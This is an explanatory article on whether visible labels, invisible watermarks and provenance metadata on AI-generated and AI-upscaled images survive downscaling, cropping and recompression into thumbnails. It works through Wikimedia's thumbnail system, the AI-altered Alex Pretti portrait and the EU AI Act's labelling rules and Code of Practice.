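# Labels and watermarks on AI-generated and AI-upscaled images, and whether they survive in thumbnails

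## How images become thumbnails and where a label can sit

AI labels and watermarks let a viewer or a program learn that an AI model produced or altered a digital image. They range from a word in the corner of the picture to an invisible signal spread through it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) lists the EU, China and California among the jurisdictions that now require such marks, and many websites have their own rules. The rules cover AI-generated images, whose content a model wholly or largely produced. Some also cover AI-upscaled images, existing pictures that a model has enlarged by filling in detail the original did not record.

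Many people first see an image as a thumbnail, a small copy in a search result, feed, gallery or article. A label that is easy to read on the full-size image may be tiny or missing in the thumbnail.

### From upload to search result

In a hypothetical example, a Wikipedia editor asks an image model for a view of a Roman harbour and gets a file 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 tall. A pixel is one dot in the grid of coloured dots that makes up a digital image, and resolution here means the size of that grid, about 1.6 million pixels in this case. The editor prints "AI-generated" in the lower right corner in letters 40 pixels tall and uploads the file to Wikimedia Commons, the media library that supplies most of Wikipedia's pictures.

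Commons stores the original file, but readers of an article rarely receive it because their browsers request a copy of a certain width. According to Wikitech's *Thumbor* documentation, the servers look for a ready-made copy in a cache, then in storage. If neither has one, Thumbor, Wikimedia's thumbnail-making program, fetches the original, shrinks it and saves the result for later readers. A thumbnail is therefore a new file, and it lacks anything Thumbor doesn't carry over from the original.

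MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, makes thumbnails in fixed widths. Its *Common thumbnail sizes* page lists eleven standard steps from 20 to 3,840 pixels. The default in articles is 250 pixels (it was 220 until 2025), ordinary galleries fit each picture into a box of 120 by 120, and the drop-down list under the search bar uses 60. If an editor asks for a width between two steps, the server sends the next size up and the browser shrinks it again. Wikimedia Phabricator's *De-fragment thumbnail sizes in mediawiki*, the engineers' task for this change, gives the example of a 110-pixel request answered with a 120-pixel file. It also lists a day of traffic from before the change, when the front cache served about 156 million requests for the 220-pixel width, the most of any size, and about 112 million for 40 pixels, a common size for icons.

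Shrinking an image in this way is called downscaling. At 250 pixels wide, the harbour image is 375 pixels tall, and each pixel represents a patch of roughly four by four pixels in the original. The software sets its colour by blending the colours in and around that patch. The copy has about 94% fewer pixels than the original and loses any detail too fine for the new pixel grid. The label's letters are just under 10 pixels tall in this copy, about 3 in the gallery box and a little over 2 in the search list. Wikipedia offers screens with a high pixel density a copy with twice the width and height in pixels, which reduces the loss of detail somewhat, but the label appears no larger on the screen.

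The page layout then crops the image. When a reader hovers over a link, Wikipedia shows a preview card with a picture, which the code in Wikimedia's source file *ui/thumbnail.js* limits to a centred window of at most 320 by 200 pixels for a wide image or 203 by 250 for a tall one. A copy of the harbour 320 pixels wide and 480 tall would lose 115 rows each from the top and bottom and about 58 columns from each side. The label is in the cropped area, so the preview doesn't show it, but the full-size file still has it.

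Wikipedia's search results page crops differently. Its specification on Wikimedia Phabricator has the picture fill a square and align to the top, which cuts off the lowest third of the harbour picture. A label along the top edge would survive on the search page but still be cropped out of the preview card. In the discussion that Seddon (2022) opened under *Result thumbnails questions*, one participant said that aligning to the top would make cropped faces less likely, but conceded that they "still can't predict what'll fall off".

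Next, somebody copies the picture to another site, which usually recompresses it. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, saves space by describing each small block of pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounding the amount of each pattern, with the heaviest rounding on the fine ones. Saving the file again repeats the rounding. *TrueFake* (2025), a dataset built by passing 60,000 images through Facebook, X and Telegram, documents recompression on all three networks and resizing under certain conditions.

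Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) collected 9,646 web copies of 162 viral images for *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*. Roughly half of the copies had been cropped, typically along one axis, although most still had more than 70 to 80% of the original width and height. JPEG quality settings were mostly between 70 and 95 out of 100, which is fairly light compression. But the researchers discarded every copy whose shorter side was under 256 pixels, so their collection leaves out most real thumbnails and understates how much circulation damages small marks.

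Finally, a search engine finds the page. Google says its choice of preview image is completely automated, though site owners can nominate a preferred one. It advises them not to nominate an image that contains text, which would seem to include a printed label. If a site blocks Google from showing its full-size pictures in image search, Google shows a thumbnail it made when it crawled the page. If the Roman harbour image is labelled only after that crawl, searchers may keep seeing the unlabelled thumbnail for a while.

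### Making a small image large again

Someone who has only the thumbnail may want a bigger picture, and there are two quite different ways to get one.

Conventional upscaling interpolates, calculating each new pixel from the recorded pixels around it. The common bicubic method uses the sixteen nearest pixels, in a four-by-four square (Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah, 2026, *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling*). The enlarged image is soft at the edges, and interpolation cannot recover detail lost in downscaling.

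Nothing else has either, and the reason is a matter of counting. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah write about satellite pictures, but the arithmetic holds for any image. Leaving aside rounding, they describe downscaling as

y = Dx

where x is the large image, y the small one and D the shrinking operation. If D reduces width and height by a factor s, then x has s² unknown values for every value in y. At a factor of four that is sixteen unknowns for each known number. At least s² − 1 of them for each known value (fifteen, at a factor of four) can vary without changing y at all. A simple case shows it: four pixels with brightness 100, 100, 100 and 100 average to 100, and so do four with 0, 200, 0 and 200. One patch is flat grey and the other is striped, and a thumbnail made by averaging is the same for both.

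An AI upscaler, trained on many images, predicts what the large version probably looked like, though more than one version is possible. *Hallucination Score* (2025) distinguishes older upscaling models from generative ones. The older models are trained to minimise average error pixel by pixel, so they average over the possible versions, and their output is blurry where those versions differ. A generative model produces one possible version and renders it sharply, whether or not it is right. *VHA* (2026) separates two faults that can result, adding content the original does not support and altering details that were there.

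Wikimedia Commons' guideline page *Upscaling* includes two AI enlargements of a 1938 newsprint photograph of the Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum. Her nose, eye colour and direction of gaze differ between the two. Both render black marks on the print as part of the subject, and one removes what may be a ring. Commons discourages upscaled files in general, partly because of problems like these.

Generative upscalers can change text, so a model that enlarges a thumbnail may turn a small but legible "AI-generated" label into letter-like shapes. If an upscaler stays faithful to its input, shrinking the enlarged picture to its old size averages away most of the detail the upscaler added. The thumbnail of an AI-upscaled photograph can then look almost exactly like the thumbnail of the original, so a viewer can tell them apart only by the label.

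### Four places for a mark

The editor in the example used an in-image label, a visible word or icon made of the picture's own pixels. It goes wherever those pixels go, without any support from the site. Anyone who can see it and knows the language can read it. But its size and position are fixed relative to the picture, so shrinking the picture shrinks the label, and a crop can cut it off. In a software forum thread on *Marking of AI Images in the EU*, a website builder points out that text that is readable at 900 pixels can disappear in a three-column grid on a phone. The builder also complains that a site with hundreds of pictures has to export each one again, once per language if the site has several.

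A site-drawn label avoids both problems. The website or app adds a word or icon over or beside the image when it displays it, and can size the label to suit the thumbnail. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all have such labels. But the label isn't part of the image file, so a visitor who saves the picture gets a copy without it, and another site showing the same file has to detect that it needs a label and draw one itself.

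The other two kinds are meant for software to read. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in two stages. The first embeds the signal, either in a finished picture or while the model is still generating it, as Google's SynthID does. The second extracts the signal and compares it with a reference or a secret key. A person without access to the right detector can't read the watermark. The pattern stays with the pixels, as a printed label does, and the paper lists compression, cropping, resizing and added noise among the ordinary operations it has to withstand.

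Provenance metadata is information stored in the file but outside the pixels. It can be a plain text field, like those in which cameras record the date and the photographer's name, or a signed record. The best-known signed format is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA (2025) says it built the format on existing standards such as X.509 certificates, which also secure websites. The signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it since.

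Shrinking an image does not damage its metadata, but the program that makes the thumbnail may not copy it. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, one Wikimedia developer defended stripping metadata as the only sensible way to keep thumbnail files small. A user replied that a 500-byte comment took almost no effort to copy. *Give Thumbor ability to filter EXIF fields* records Wikimedia's later work to keep some camera fields and drop others. The image optimiser from Fastly, which delivers images for other websites, removes all metadata by default, though Fastly now also offers to pass Content Credentials through.

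| Kind of mark | Who can read it | What ordinary handling threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| In-image label | Anyone who can make out the word or icon | Downscaling, cropping, heavy recompression |
| Site-drawn label | Visitors to the site or app that draws it | Saving the image or showing it elsewhere |
| Invisible watermark | Software with the right detector or key | Downscaling, cropping, recompression |
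| Provenance metadata | Software that looks for it, and people to whom a site displays it | Any step that writes a new file without copying it |

One image can carry several of these at once. Meta, for instance, uses visible and invisible watermarks together, according to Cao and colleagues, and adds labels that follow the coalition's standard.

### What it means for a mark to survive

When people say that a mark "survives" in a thumbnail, they may mean that it is still in the thumbnail's file, that software can detect it, that a person looking for it can read it, or that a person not looking for it notices it.

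A mark can survive in a thumbnail without being detected, noticed or understood. Suppose the harbour picture also had an invisible watermark. The 250-pixel copy might keep a trace of the pattern too weak for the detector to tell from chance. Even if the detector does find it, the reader of the article won't know unless a website displays the result. The printed label could be just legible to somebody who looks closely at the corner, while nearly everyone else scrolls past without noticing it. A viewer can also notice an icon without knowing what it means.

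Conversely, a site can draw a large, clear label over a thumbnail whose file contains no mark of any kind. Every visitor may notice the label, but anyone who saves the picture will have an unmarked copy.

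## When an image counts as AI-generated or AI-upscaled

A rule that requires labels has to specify which images need one. The Roman harbour picture is an easy case because a model made all of it. Harder cases usually begin with a real photograph that software then changes, from sharpening it slightly to inventing part of a face.

One rule could require a label whenever an AI model has processed the picture. Another could require one whenever the model has added detail that the source did not record. A third could require one only if the change might lead a viewer to a different conclusion. The same picture can need a label under one rule but not under another.

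### From sharpening to full generation

Sharpening an old photograph raises the contrast along edges already in it. Noise removal smooths out random speckle, and perhaps some real skin texture too. Both count under the tool test if an AI model does them, but neither adds much to the image.

Colourising adds a lot, because the film recorded only brightness and the software has to estimate every colour, but it leaves the shapes alone. AI upscaling adds fine detail, such as grass and leaves on the hillside, and the woman's eyelashes, skin and jawline. Removing the stranger requires the software to make up the ground behind him. In the most extreme case, a model generates the whole scene from a written request.

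How much of a picture an edit changes is a poor guide to how much the edit matters. Colourising a photo of people on a hill changes the entire picture, while removing a stranger from it might change 2%, but the removal is worse for anybody who wants to know who was there that day.

In *AI Enhancement Isn't Assistance—It's Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, a column for documentary film-makers, anlen and Cizek think invented foliage is unlikely to do serious harm but an invented face is far more consequential. Their example is a security-camera frame of a person forty feet away, whose face may occupy only a few dozen pixels. An upscaler can add eyelashes and a sharper jaw that the camera never captured. Eric Yang, the chief executive of Topaz Labs, which sells upscaling software, told them that enhancement synthesises detail rather than finding it, and urged caution with forensic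 material.

Whether changes to foliage or feathers are harmless depends on who is looking at the image. In *Use of AI upscaling*, a discussion on the forum of the wildlife-recording site iNaturalist, a user posted a bird photograph before and after upscaling. The key features looked right, but the number of wing feathers seemed to have changed considerably. Another participant noticed that an upscaled flycatcher had turned slightly more orange, with less contrast between cheek and throat. Most people would never notice this, but it might mislead a biologist comparing two populations of similar birds.

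The term "AI-upscaled" covers methods that differ in how much they can change the original image. Documentary magazine describes one that leaves the existing pixels alone and infers only the new ones between them, and another that lets the model alter existing texture a little. The second usually looks more natural, but a person in the picture may no longer look quite like themselves.

### The portrait of Alex Pretti

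In January 2026 federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse with the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A poor-quality photograph of his official VA portrait soon circulated online. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), somebody, probably an ordinary internet user, ran it through a generative AI model to get a clearer image.

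The result had broader shoulders, more tanned skin and a less pronounced nose. In the side-by-side comparison that the fact-checking site Snopes published, the AI version also has more hair and a fuller face and neck. The embroidered text on Pretti's scrubs came out garbled.

MS NOW, the American cable news channel formerly called MSNBC, showed this version on its programme *Deadline: White House* and used it on its website and YouTube channel. A spokesperson told Snopes that the network had used the image without knowing it was altered. PetaPixel found that the *Daily Mail* and *International Business Times* also ran it.

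MS NOW also used the AI-altered image of Alex Pretti as a YouTube thumbnail. In an editor's note on YouTube, quoted in TheWrap's *Joe Rogan Mocks AI-Altered Alex Pretti Image Accidentally Aired by MS NOW*, the network said it had replaced the video's original thumbnail because that was "an AI-enhanced image of Alex Pretti". Anyone who scrolled past the original thumbnail without opening the video probably never saw the correction.

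A faithful upscale looks almost the same as its original once a website shrinks it again. This upscale was not faithful, and the width of the shoulders and the colour of the skin are large enough features to remain visible in a small copy. Downscaling first removes fine detail such as the garbled embroidery, which was the best clue that something was wrong.

The missing label also hurt the network. The podcaster Joe Rogan assumed that MS NOW had itself altered the picture, making the victim handsomer so that viewers would be more sympathetic. An "AI-upscaled" label would have given the network's picture editors a reason to look for the original, though it would not have revealed who made the image.

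A second AI image from the same killing, separate from the portrait, showed the struggle just before the shooting. Somebody had made it from an extremely blurry video still. *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (Thompson, 2026) pointed out an agent with no head and no hands. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026), which appears to check the same image, identified Google's Gemini as the tool and rejected the claim that Pretti was holding a gun, because the object was a phone. Unlike the portrait, which changed a man's appearance, this image was wrong on the main factual question people were asking about the shooting.

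### Two versions of Umm Kulthum

Anybody can check the Pretti portrait against the picture it came from. The 1938 newsprint photograph of Umm Kulthum is harder to check because the print is damaged and unclear.

The two AI upscales on Wikimedia Commons described earlier turn black marks from damage into part of the singer. They also remove possible details as if they were damage. Besides the possible ring, one version removes what may be a thin bracelet, and the other removes what may be a second bracelet. The two also differ in details that are unclear in the print, such as the fabric of her dress and the width and material of the bracelets.

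If the two versions show her with different eye colours, at least one must be wrong, and we can't tell which from the print. A model's output can match every recorded pixel and still show a different person. According to Commons, even a single service can give different results at different times.

The guesses are also biased. The Commons page warns that upscaled portraits can shift towards modern American make-up, teeth and facial expressions, and that flagpoles in nineteenth-century street scenes can turn into television aerials. A viewer who sees only one upscale has no second version to compare it with, and so may not suspect these changes.

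### What the European Commission counts as editing

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to disclose between providers and deployers. Article 50(2) requires the provider, who develops an AI system or offers it under their own name, to mark its output in a way software can read. Article 50(4) requires the deployer, who uses the system for professional purposes, to tell people when an image is a deep fake. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

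The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) interpret both duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Points 89 to 92 cover three exceptions to the provider's duty to mark content. The first is for AI that assists with standard editing, which the Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. The second is for AI that does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The third is for law enforcement. An edit is too substantial if it materially changes the content's meaning, style or intent, and the Commission wants this judged case by case. If one program can make both minor and major edits, the duty applies only to the major ones.

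Many edits are exempt from marking, including sharpening, noise reduction, removing red-eye and dust spots, converting black-and-white pictures to colour, and "pixel filling for aspect ratio adaptation or enhanced clarity". Edits that require a mark include face replacement, "substantial facial modification", altering a person's body shape or skin colour, and adding or removing objects or people in a way that changes the meaning.

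AI upscaling of a face could go on either list. It can fairly be described as filling in pixels for clarity, and somebody who upscales a blurry portrait usually wants the same face, only clearer. But a generative upscaler generates something new, which the Commission's description of standard editing excludes. If the upscaler changes the shape of the nose, that could also fairly be called "substantial facial modification".

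The Pretti portrait is one of the easier cases because the new shoulders and skin tone closely match two of the changes that require a mark. A careful upscale of a tiny face is harder to classify. To decide whether the model substantially modified the face, somebody would have to compare the output with what the person looked like, but the upscaler has only the blurry input. The guidelines give no example of an upscaled face, so the question remains open. A cautious provider could avoid it by marking every upscale.

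Colourising raises a similar but smaller problem. The Commission exempts it from marking but requires a mark when a person's skin colour is altered, and software that colourises a portrait has to choose a skin colour. Presumably the Commission meant the skin-colour rule to cover changes to a colour that the photograph had recorded.

### When an upscale becomes a deep fake

The deployer's duty depends on a separate definition, that of a deep fake. The Act defines a deep fake as a picture, video or sound recording that an AI system made or altered and that people could wrongly take for genuine or accurate. It must also resemble an "existing" person, thing, place or event. In points 113 to 116, the European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented person can therefore qualify, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel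 Tower does not.

Whether an image counts as a deep fake depends on how it would appear to the people likely to see it, including children and others who know little about AI, and on what they expect in that setting. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. A photorealistic image is more likely to count as a deep fake, but photorealism is not decisive.

Point 116 excludes manipulation of insignificant aspects of an existing picture. Examples include colour correction, noise reduction, removing a passer-by from the background, and "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements". Rescaling a product photograph for an advertisement is also likely to be minor. But the Commission treats journalism more strictly, and warns that substantial AI editing of even the background of a news photograph may affect whether people find it authentic.

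By that reasoning, a European newsroom that upscaled a victim's portrait itself, and got a different-looking man, would struggle to call the result cosmetic. MS NOW, by contrast, took its image from the internet. Under the guidelines, broadcasters and platforms that only pass on AI content made by others are not deployers, and private, non-professional use falls outside the Act. So if the Pretti case happened in Europe today, neither a private person who made the image nor a broadcaster that took it from the internet would have to label it visibly. The company behind the upscaler might have to add a machine-readable mark, which viewers can't see. The Commission strongly encourages those who pass content on to preserve such marks, but the Act does not make them liable.

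### The rules on Commons and Wikipedia

As of June 2026, the Wikimedia Commons guideline tells uploaders that they should generally not upscale images, especially with AI. Commons prefers to host the original and let users enlarge it themselves. It makes exceptions when a Wikimedia project has agreed to use a specific upscaled image, or when the upscaled version is the only one available.

An AI-upscaled picture allowed as an exception must carry a standard notice, called a template, on its file page to identify it as AI-upscaled. Ideally, the page's description also names the software. If the original is accessible, it should be uploaded to Commons as a separate file, with a prominent link from the upscaled version. Perspective correction, which stretches parts of a picture, does not count as upscaling, though editors should still record it.

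If the original newsprint scan is kept, a reader who doubts the shape of Umm Kulthum's nose can open the scan and see that the shape is unclear, which a label can't show. But the notice is on the file's own page, so it doesn't appear when the picture is shown as a thumbnail.

The software used to upscale an image is often unknown, too. A December 2024 copy of *Category:Upscaling*, the Wikimedia Commons listing for upscaled files, has 817 files under "AI upscaler software unknown", 226 under the app Remini and 104 under Topaz.

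Under English Wikipedia's image style guide, *Manual of Style/Images*, editors should generally not use AI upscaling to improve old or low-resolution images. If an article does use an upscaled image, the caption should mention it. Readers of the article can then see the disclosure, which they can't with Commons's template, but the caption doesn't accompany the image in search results or preview cards.

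The rule came from a discussion on Wikipedia's Manual of Style talk page in May 2023. An editor named Belbury noticed that users were replacing a 1959 film still of the Indian actor Raj Kapoor with an AI upscale, and asked whether this was routine cleanup or something readers needed to know about. One participant thought the AI had improved the eyebrows but made an ear worse. Another, Masem, opposed nearly all upscaled images because the added information might come from copyrighted sources. Orange Suede Sofa replied that shrinking an image also depends on the choice of algorithm and changes the information in it, and that Wikipedia shrinks images on nearly every page with a picture.

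The reply is correct about the algorithms, but it omits that upscaling adds detail that looks as if the camera recorded it. Shrinking loses detail, and a reader can usually tell that a small picture lacks it.

Belbury added the new paragraph that August, telling editors to prefer "original historical images" to AI upscales. By March 2026 editors had extended the sentence to original photographs of people, singling out portraits as anlen and Cizek do. Wikipedia's instructions for its warning banner, *Template:Upscaled images/doc*, describe the typical fault as excessive, invented detail on the eyes, nose and mouth, while the clothes and background stay largely unchanged.

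Some editors disagree with such a strict rule. A separate page, Wikipedia's AI guidelines, opposes most wholly AI-generated pictures but allows that upscaling might be appropriate in some contexts. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* also lists the rule against wholly generated images separately from the rule on upscaling. The first is policy, and the second is part of the style guide, which allows occasional exceptions.

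The two approaches give different answers for the photograph on the hillside:

| Edit | European Commission | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpening | Exempt as standard editing | Acceptable, with no caption note if the content is materially unchanged |
| Noise removal | Exempt if the meaning stays the same | Removing specks and scratches is usually acceptable, but perhaps not in historical photographs |
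| Colourising | Exempt | Editors should not usually do it |
| AI upscaling of a landscape | Not named, but probably exempt as pixel filling | Generally avoid, and disclose in the caption |
| AI upscaling of a face | Unclear | Use the original photograph instead |
| Object removal | Machine-readable mark if it changes the meaning | Not if it materially misleads |
| Full generation | Machine-readable mark, plus a visible label if it is a deep fake | Policy against it, with some exceptions |

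The gap is clearest for colourising, which the Commission treats as a routine adjustment. Wikipedia says an editor who adds colour is likely to be doing original research, meaning publishing their own unsupported conclusions. An encyclopedia can be stricter because it is protecting a historical record and usually has the black-and-white original.

### Other laws, metadata and phone cameras

India's February 2026 amendment to its information technology rules resembles the European approach. It excludes routine or good-faith enhancement, colour adjustment and noise reduction, as long as the edit does not materially alter or misrepresent the image's substance, context or meaning. As in Europe, it is unclear whether an upscaled face qualifies for this exclusion.

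China's 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", its term for AI generation and editing of media, apply to a list of techniques that includes image enhancement and restoration. They require conspicuous labels only from services that might confuse the public, including those that generate or manipulate faces or significantly change a person's identifying features. California's AI Transparency Act distinguishes creating an image from altering one. Large providers must put a hidden disclosure in images their systems create, and must offer users the option of a visible disclosure on images they create or alter.

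Metadata can record finer distinctions than a one-word visible label. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, maintains a list of codes for how an image was made. It has separate codes for media created by a generative model, media edited with generative AI, and media altered by an algorithm in other ways. A generative upscale seems to fall under the second code and a conventional upscale under the third, but whoever enters the code has to know which kind of software they used.

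Phone cameras make the distinction harder to draw, because they can upscale a picture before the photographer sees it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in 2025, uses a generative model to fill in detail at its longest zoom settings. It records the use of AI in the photograph's Content Credentials, the signed metadata format described earlier. The phone also attaches credentials to ordinary photographs, so software that reads them can distinguish a generative zoom from a plain shot. Someone looking at a thumbnail can tell the difference only if the website displays this information.

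### Whether every AI upscale should carry a label

The main argument for labelling all AI-upscaled images is that uploaders can't easily tell which details the model invented, because the result looks sharp and plausible. The person who uploaded the Pretti portrait to Commons had found it on Reddit and, according to Wikimedia Commons, had not looked at it closely. If only "substantial" changes require a label, uploaders have to make a judgement that they often can't or won't make, whereas they can say whether they used an AI upscaler. The iNaturalist birds also support a broad rule, because an uploader can't predict which details will matter to a later viewer.

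Many photographers think a real photograph doesn't need an AI label after upscaling, because the label suggests that the photographer and the subject were never there. When Andry987 (2025) asked on Adobe's community forum whether such a photograph needed an AI mark, an experienced member replied that this was "not at all true". That was one user's opinion and not Adobe's policy.

The more serious objection is that a very broad label would give viewers little information. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 pictures, phones used AI for routine sharpening or noise removal on 900. Another 40 are generative upscales, and 10 of those noticeably change somebody's face. If the site labels everything that AI touched, 940 pictures carry the label and about 1% of them have a changed face, so viewers would soon learn to ignore it. If the site labels only the generative upscales, 40 pictures carry the label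 and a quarter of them have a changed face, which is a good reason to look twice. Broadening the label would lower that share in the same way wherever routine processing is much more common than generative upscaling.

That argument is strong against the tool test but much weaker against labelling upscales. It would weaken further if people normally took phone photographs with generative zoom, because the 40 might then rise to 400.

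The wording of a disclosure also matters. In September 2025 an X user called Christopher Webb ran a photograph of Donald Trump through an AI upscaler and asked what was happening to the president's forehead. PetaPixel (2025) reports that 4.2 million people saw the post. Webb had disclosed the edit, writing "I enhanced the image", but to most people "enhanced" means that a picture shows more of what was really there. "AI-upscaled" is better, though someone new to the subject may think it only means "made bigger". "AI added detail" would be plainer and, for a face, more useful.

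On balance, the detail test seems the best trigger for a visible label. It would exclude sharpening and ordinary noise removal but include generative upscaling of faces, lettering and anything else a viewer might use to identify a person or settle a fact. Landscapes are less clear. A site with few upscaled images, like Commons, loses little by labelling them too, while a photo-sharing app with many upscaled landscapes might reasonably disclose the upscaling only in metadata. The label should distinguish upscaled photographs from generated images, since the Pretti portrait was a distorted record of a real man, while the Roman harbour image doesn't record a real scene at all. Undeclared upscales would still go unlabelled, and detecting them is a separate problem.

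## What the rules require of a visible label

Laws on AI labels contain three separate duties: putting a machine-readable mark in the image, offering the image's creator the option to add a visible label, and showing a visible label to the public. A law can impose one of these without the others, so an image can be legal without a visible label.

Suppose a holiday company uses an image model to make a photorealistic picture of a festival in a real seaside town's harbour, then advertises the town with it. In the EU, the model's provider must add the machine-readable mark. The holiday company, as the deployer, must display a label, but nobody has to offer it a ready-made one. In California, a large provider must offer a ready-made label, but the company can turn it down. In China, the provider must print a visible label on the picture, and the company and the platform have their own duties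 once the picture goes online. In India, the service that generated the picture is responsible for both the label and the hidden mark, and large social networks must also label the picture.

### Who does what in the EU

Deployers must label deep fakes even if the provider has already marked them. According to the European Commission's guidelines, viewers must be able to perceive the label without special tools or extra steps, so a mark that only software can read is not enough. A company that builds its own image generator and publishes deep fakes made with it must add both the machine-readable mark and the label.

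The AI Act says very little about what the label should look like. Independent experts, including Bontcheva and Bechmann, supply the detail in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, whose final text the Commission published on 10 June 2026. For images, the Code normally requires providers to use at least two machine-readable layers (signed metadata and an invisible watermark). It only encourages them to build in an option that adds a visible label as soon as the image is made. A separate section covers the labels that deployers display.

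The Code is voluntary. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission and then the AI Board, which represents the member states, formally approved it as adequate on 8 and 9 July. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, of which 219 had signed the section on labelling. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed only the section on marking, so under the Code they have committed to making their output detectable but not to labelling the deep fakes they publish.

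Signatories must do whatever the Code says they "will" do, but anything it says they "may" do or are "encouraged" to do is optional. Organisations that don't sign can comply in some other way. *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*, by the digital-policy project CADE, notes that the EU's own icon is optional even where the Act requires a label.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The extension to 2 December for older systems covered only the machine-readable marks, so deployers had no extra time, even for older systems.

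Deployers don't have to label deep fakes that they generated before 2 August. For images, the date of generation seems to be the one that counts, so if the holiday company made its festival picture in July and first published it in September, the picture apparently needs no label. (The Commission is stricter about AI-written text on matters of public interest, which needs a label if it was published on or after 2 August.) The Commission encourages anyone who holds older deep fakes to label them anyway, but doesn't expect them to search whole databases. For years to come, a missing label will therefore be poor evidence that a picture is real.

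### Size, contrast and the three icons

Under the Code, the main element of the label must be the capital letters "AI", both the same height. The letters are English unless a national language law prevents that. Anyone who resizes the label must keep the letters' proportions.

The Code sets no minimum size, either in pixels or as a share of the picture. The label may appear "in different sizes depending on the context", and its contrast, colour and typeface may also vary, as long as people can read and recognise it. The Code lists high-contrast icons among its accessibility measures. It also encourages but does not require signatories whose services fall under EU accessibility law to follow the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. At their commonly used AA level, those guidelines call for a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, which is the closest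 the EU's label design comes to a numerical standard.

The accessibility measures also include compatibility with screen readers, the programs that read a page aloud to blind users. These programs don't recognize letters printed into a photograph as text, so a deployer who relies on an in-image label needs to repeat the information in the image's alternative text.

An annex to the Code provides three free icons. One has "AI" with the word "GENERATED" and is for wholly AI-generated deep fakes. Another has "AI" with "MODIFIED" and is for existing material altered with AI, so it would suit an AI-upscaled portrait that counts as a deep fake. The basic icon has only the letters "AI", and a deployer can add other wording or an interactive layer to it. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) lists black, white and half-transparent versions in SVG and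 PNG. An SVG file describes shapes, so the icon stays sharp at any size while it is a separate file. Once somebody merges it into a photograph, it shrinks and blurs with the rest of the image.

Adding a word to "AI", as in "AI GENERATED", is encouraged but not required, even though the Commission's user tests favoured it. The longer text is much wider, so its letters have to be smaller in a thumbnail label of fixed width.

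Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage a second layer of information, which might appear when the viewer clicks or hovers and say, for instance, that AI altered a face. This could answer the complaint that "AI" alone doesn't distinguish a lightly retouched image from an invented one. But the second layer works only on websites that support it.

### On the picture or drawn over it

The rules on placement are stricter than those on size. The label must allow "immediate recognition" without requiring "sustained attention" or any action by the viewer, so a label that appears only on hovering would not comply for an ordinary deep fake. The label also needs enough space around it to stand apart from other elements on the screen, and it must remain visible against any background.

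Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to embed the label directly in the content unless an equivalent is available, such as an interface overlay that appears to the viewer to be on the picture. A label drawn by the site can therefore comply, but a deployer who chooses one must still make its best effort to take account of how the picture will spread afterwards.

The Code's general rule for images is that the label goes on the picture or appears to be on it. It allows labels beside the frame for artistic and satirical works, and for deep fakes that stay inside a company. English Wikipedia asks for upscaling to be disclosed in the caption, which wouldn't meet the general rule. Volunteers who edit Wikipedia in their spare time are outside the Act, so this matters mainly to museums, newspapers and businesses that might copy the practice.

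The label must go where no other overlay will cover it, and the Code gives the top right corner as an example. This is sensible because many sites put a video's duration or a row of buttons in the lower corners, but it doesn't protect the label from cropping. Wikipedia's preview cards show only the centre of a tall picture, so they would cut off a label in any corner.

### What the Code says about small copies

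The Code doesn't mention thumbnails. It sets no minimum for small screens and no test of whether a label remains readable after a site shrinks the picture. Its closest rule is for video, where the label must appear at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, partly because people take screenshots and cut clips. It has no equivalent rule for still images that someone crops or shrinks.

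The same document does cover downscaling for hidden marks. As far as is technically feasible, providers must make their marking and detection robust to typical processing, including cropping, "up/downscaling", recompression and screenshots. So the EU expects software to recognise the festival picture after a website shrinks it, but has no matching test for whether a person could still read the label.

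According to PPC Land's summary of the Commission's guidance on the icons, the icon must stay visible when people reshare or download the content. If that applied literally, a label drawn by the site would rarely be enough, because it disappears when a visitor saves the picture. The Code is less strict: it encourages signatories to work with publishers and platforms "on a best effort basis" to preserve the label, and it expressly permits overlays. The Code's wording is the safer guide because signatories have agreed to follow it, though a cautious deployer would embed the label in the image to satisfy both.

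### First exposure

The best argument that EU law already covers thumbnails is that Article 50(5) of the AI Act requires people to receive the disclosure no later than when they first interact with the content or are first exposed to it.

The European Commission interprets first exposure separately for each person. If the festival picture reaches 10,000 people, there are 10,000 first exposures, and a label that only the earliest viewers saw does not inform the rest. Exposure means any moment when a person is reasonably likely to encounter the output and perceive the disclosure. The Commission's examples include coming across a deep fake while scrolling on social media.

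People scrolling usually see a reduced copy of an image, and often a cropped one. If that is the first exposure, a label that becomes readable only after a tap comes too late. Under the guidelines, a disclosure also isn't clear if people can easily overlook it in normal conditions. The harbour label described earlier, with letters 3 pixels tall in a gallery thumbnail, would surely fail this test even though it is still in the image.

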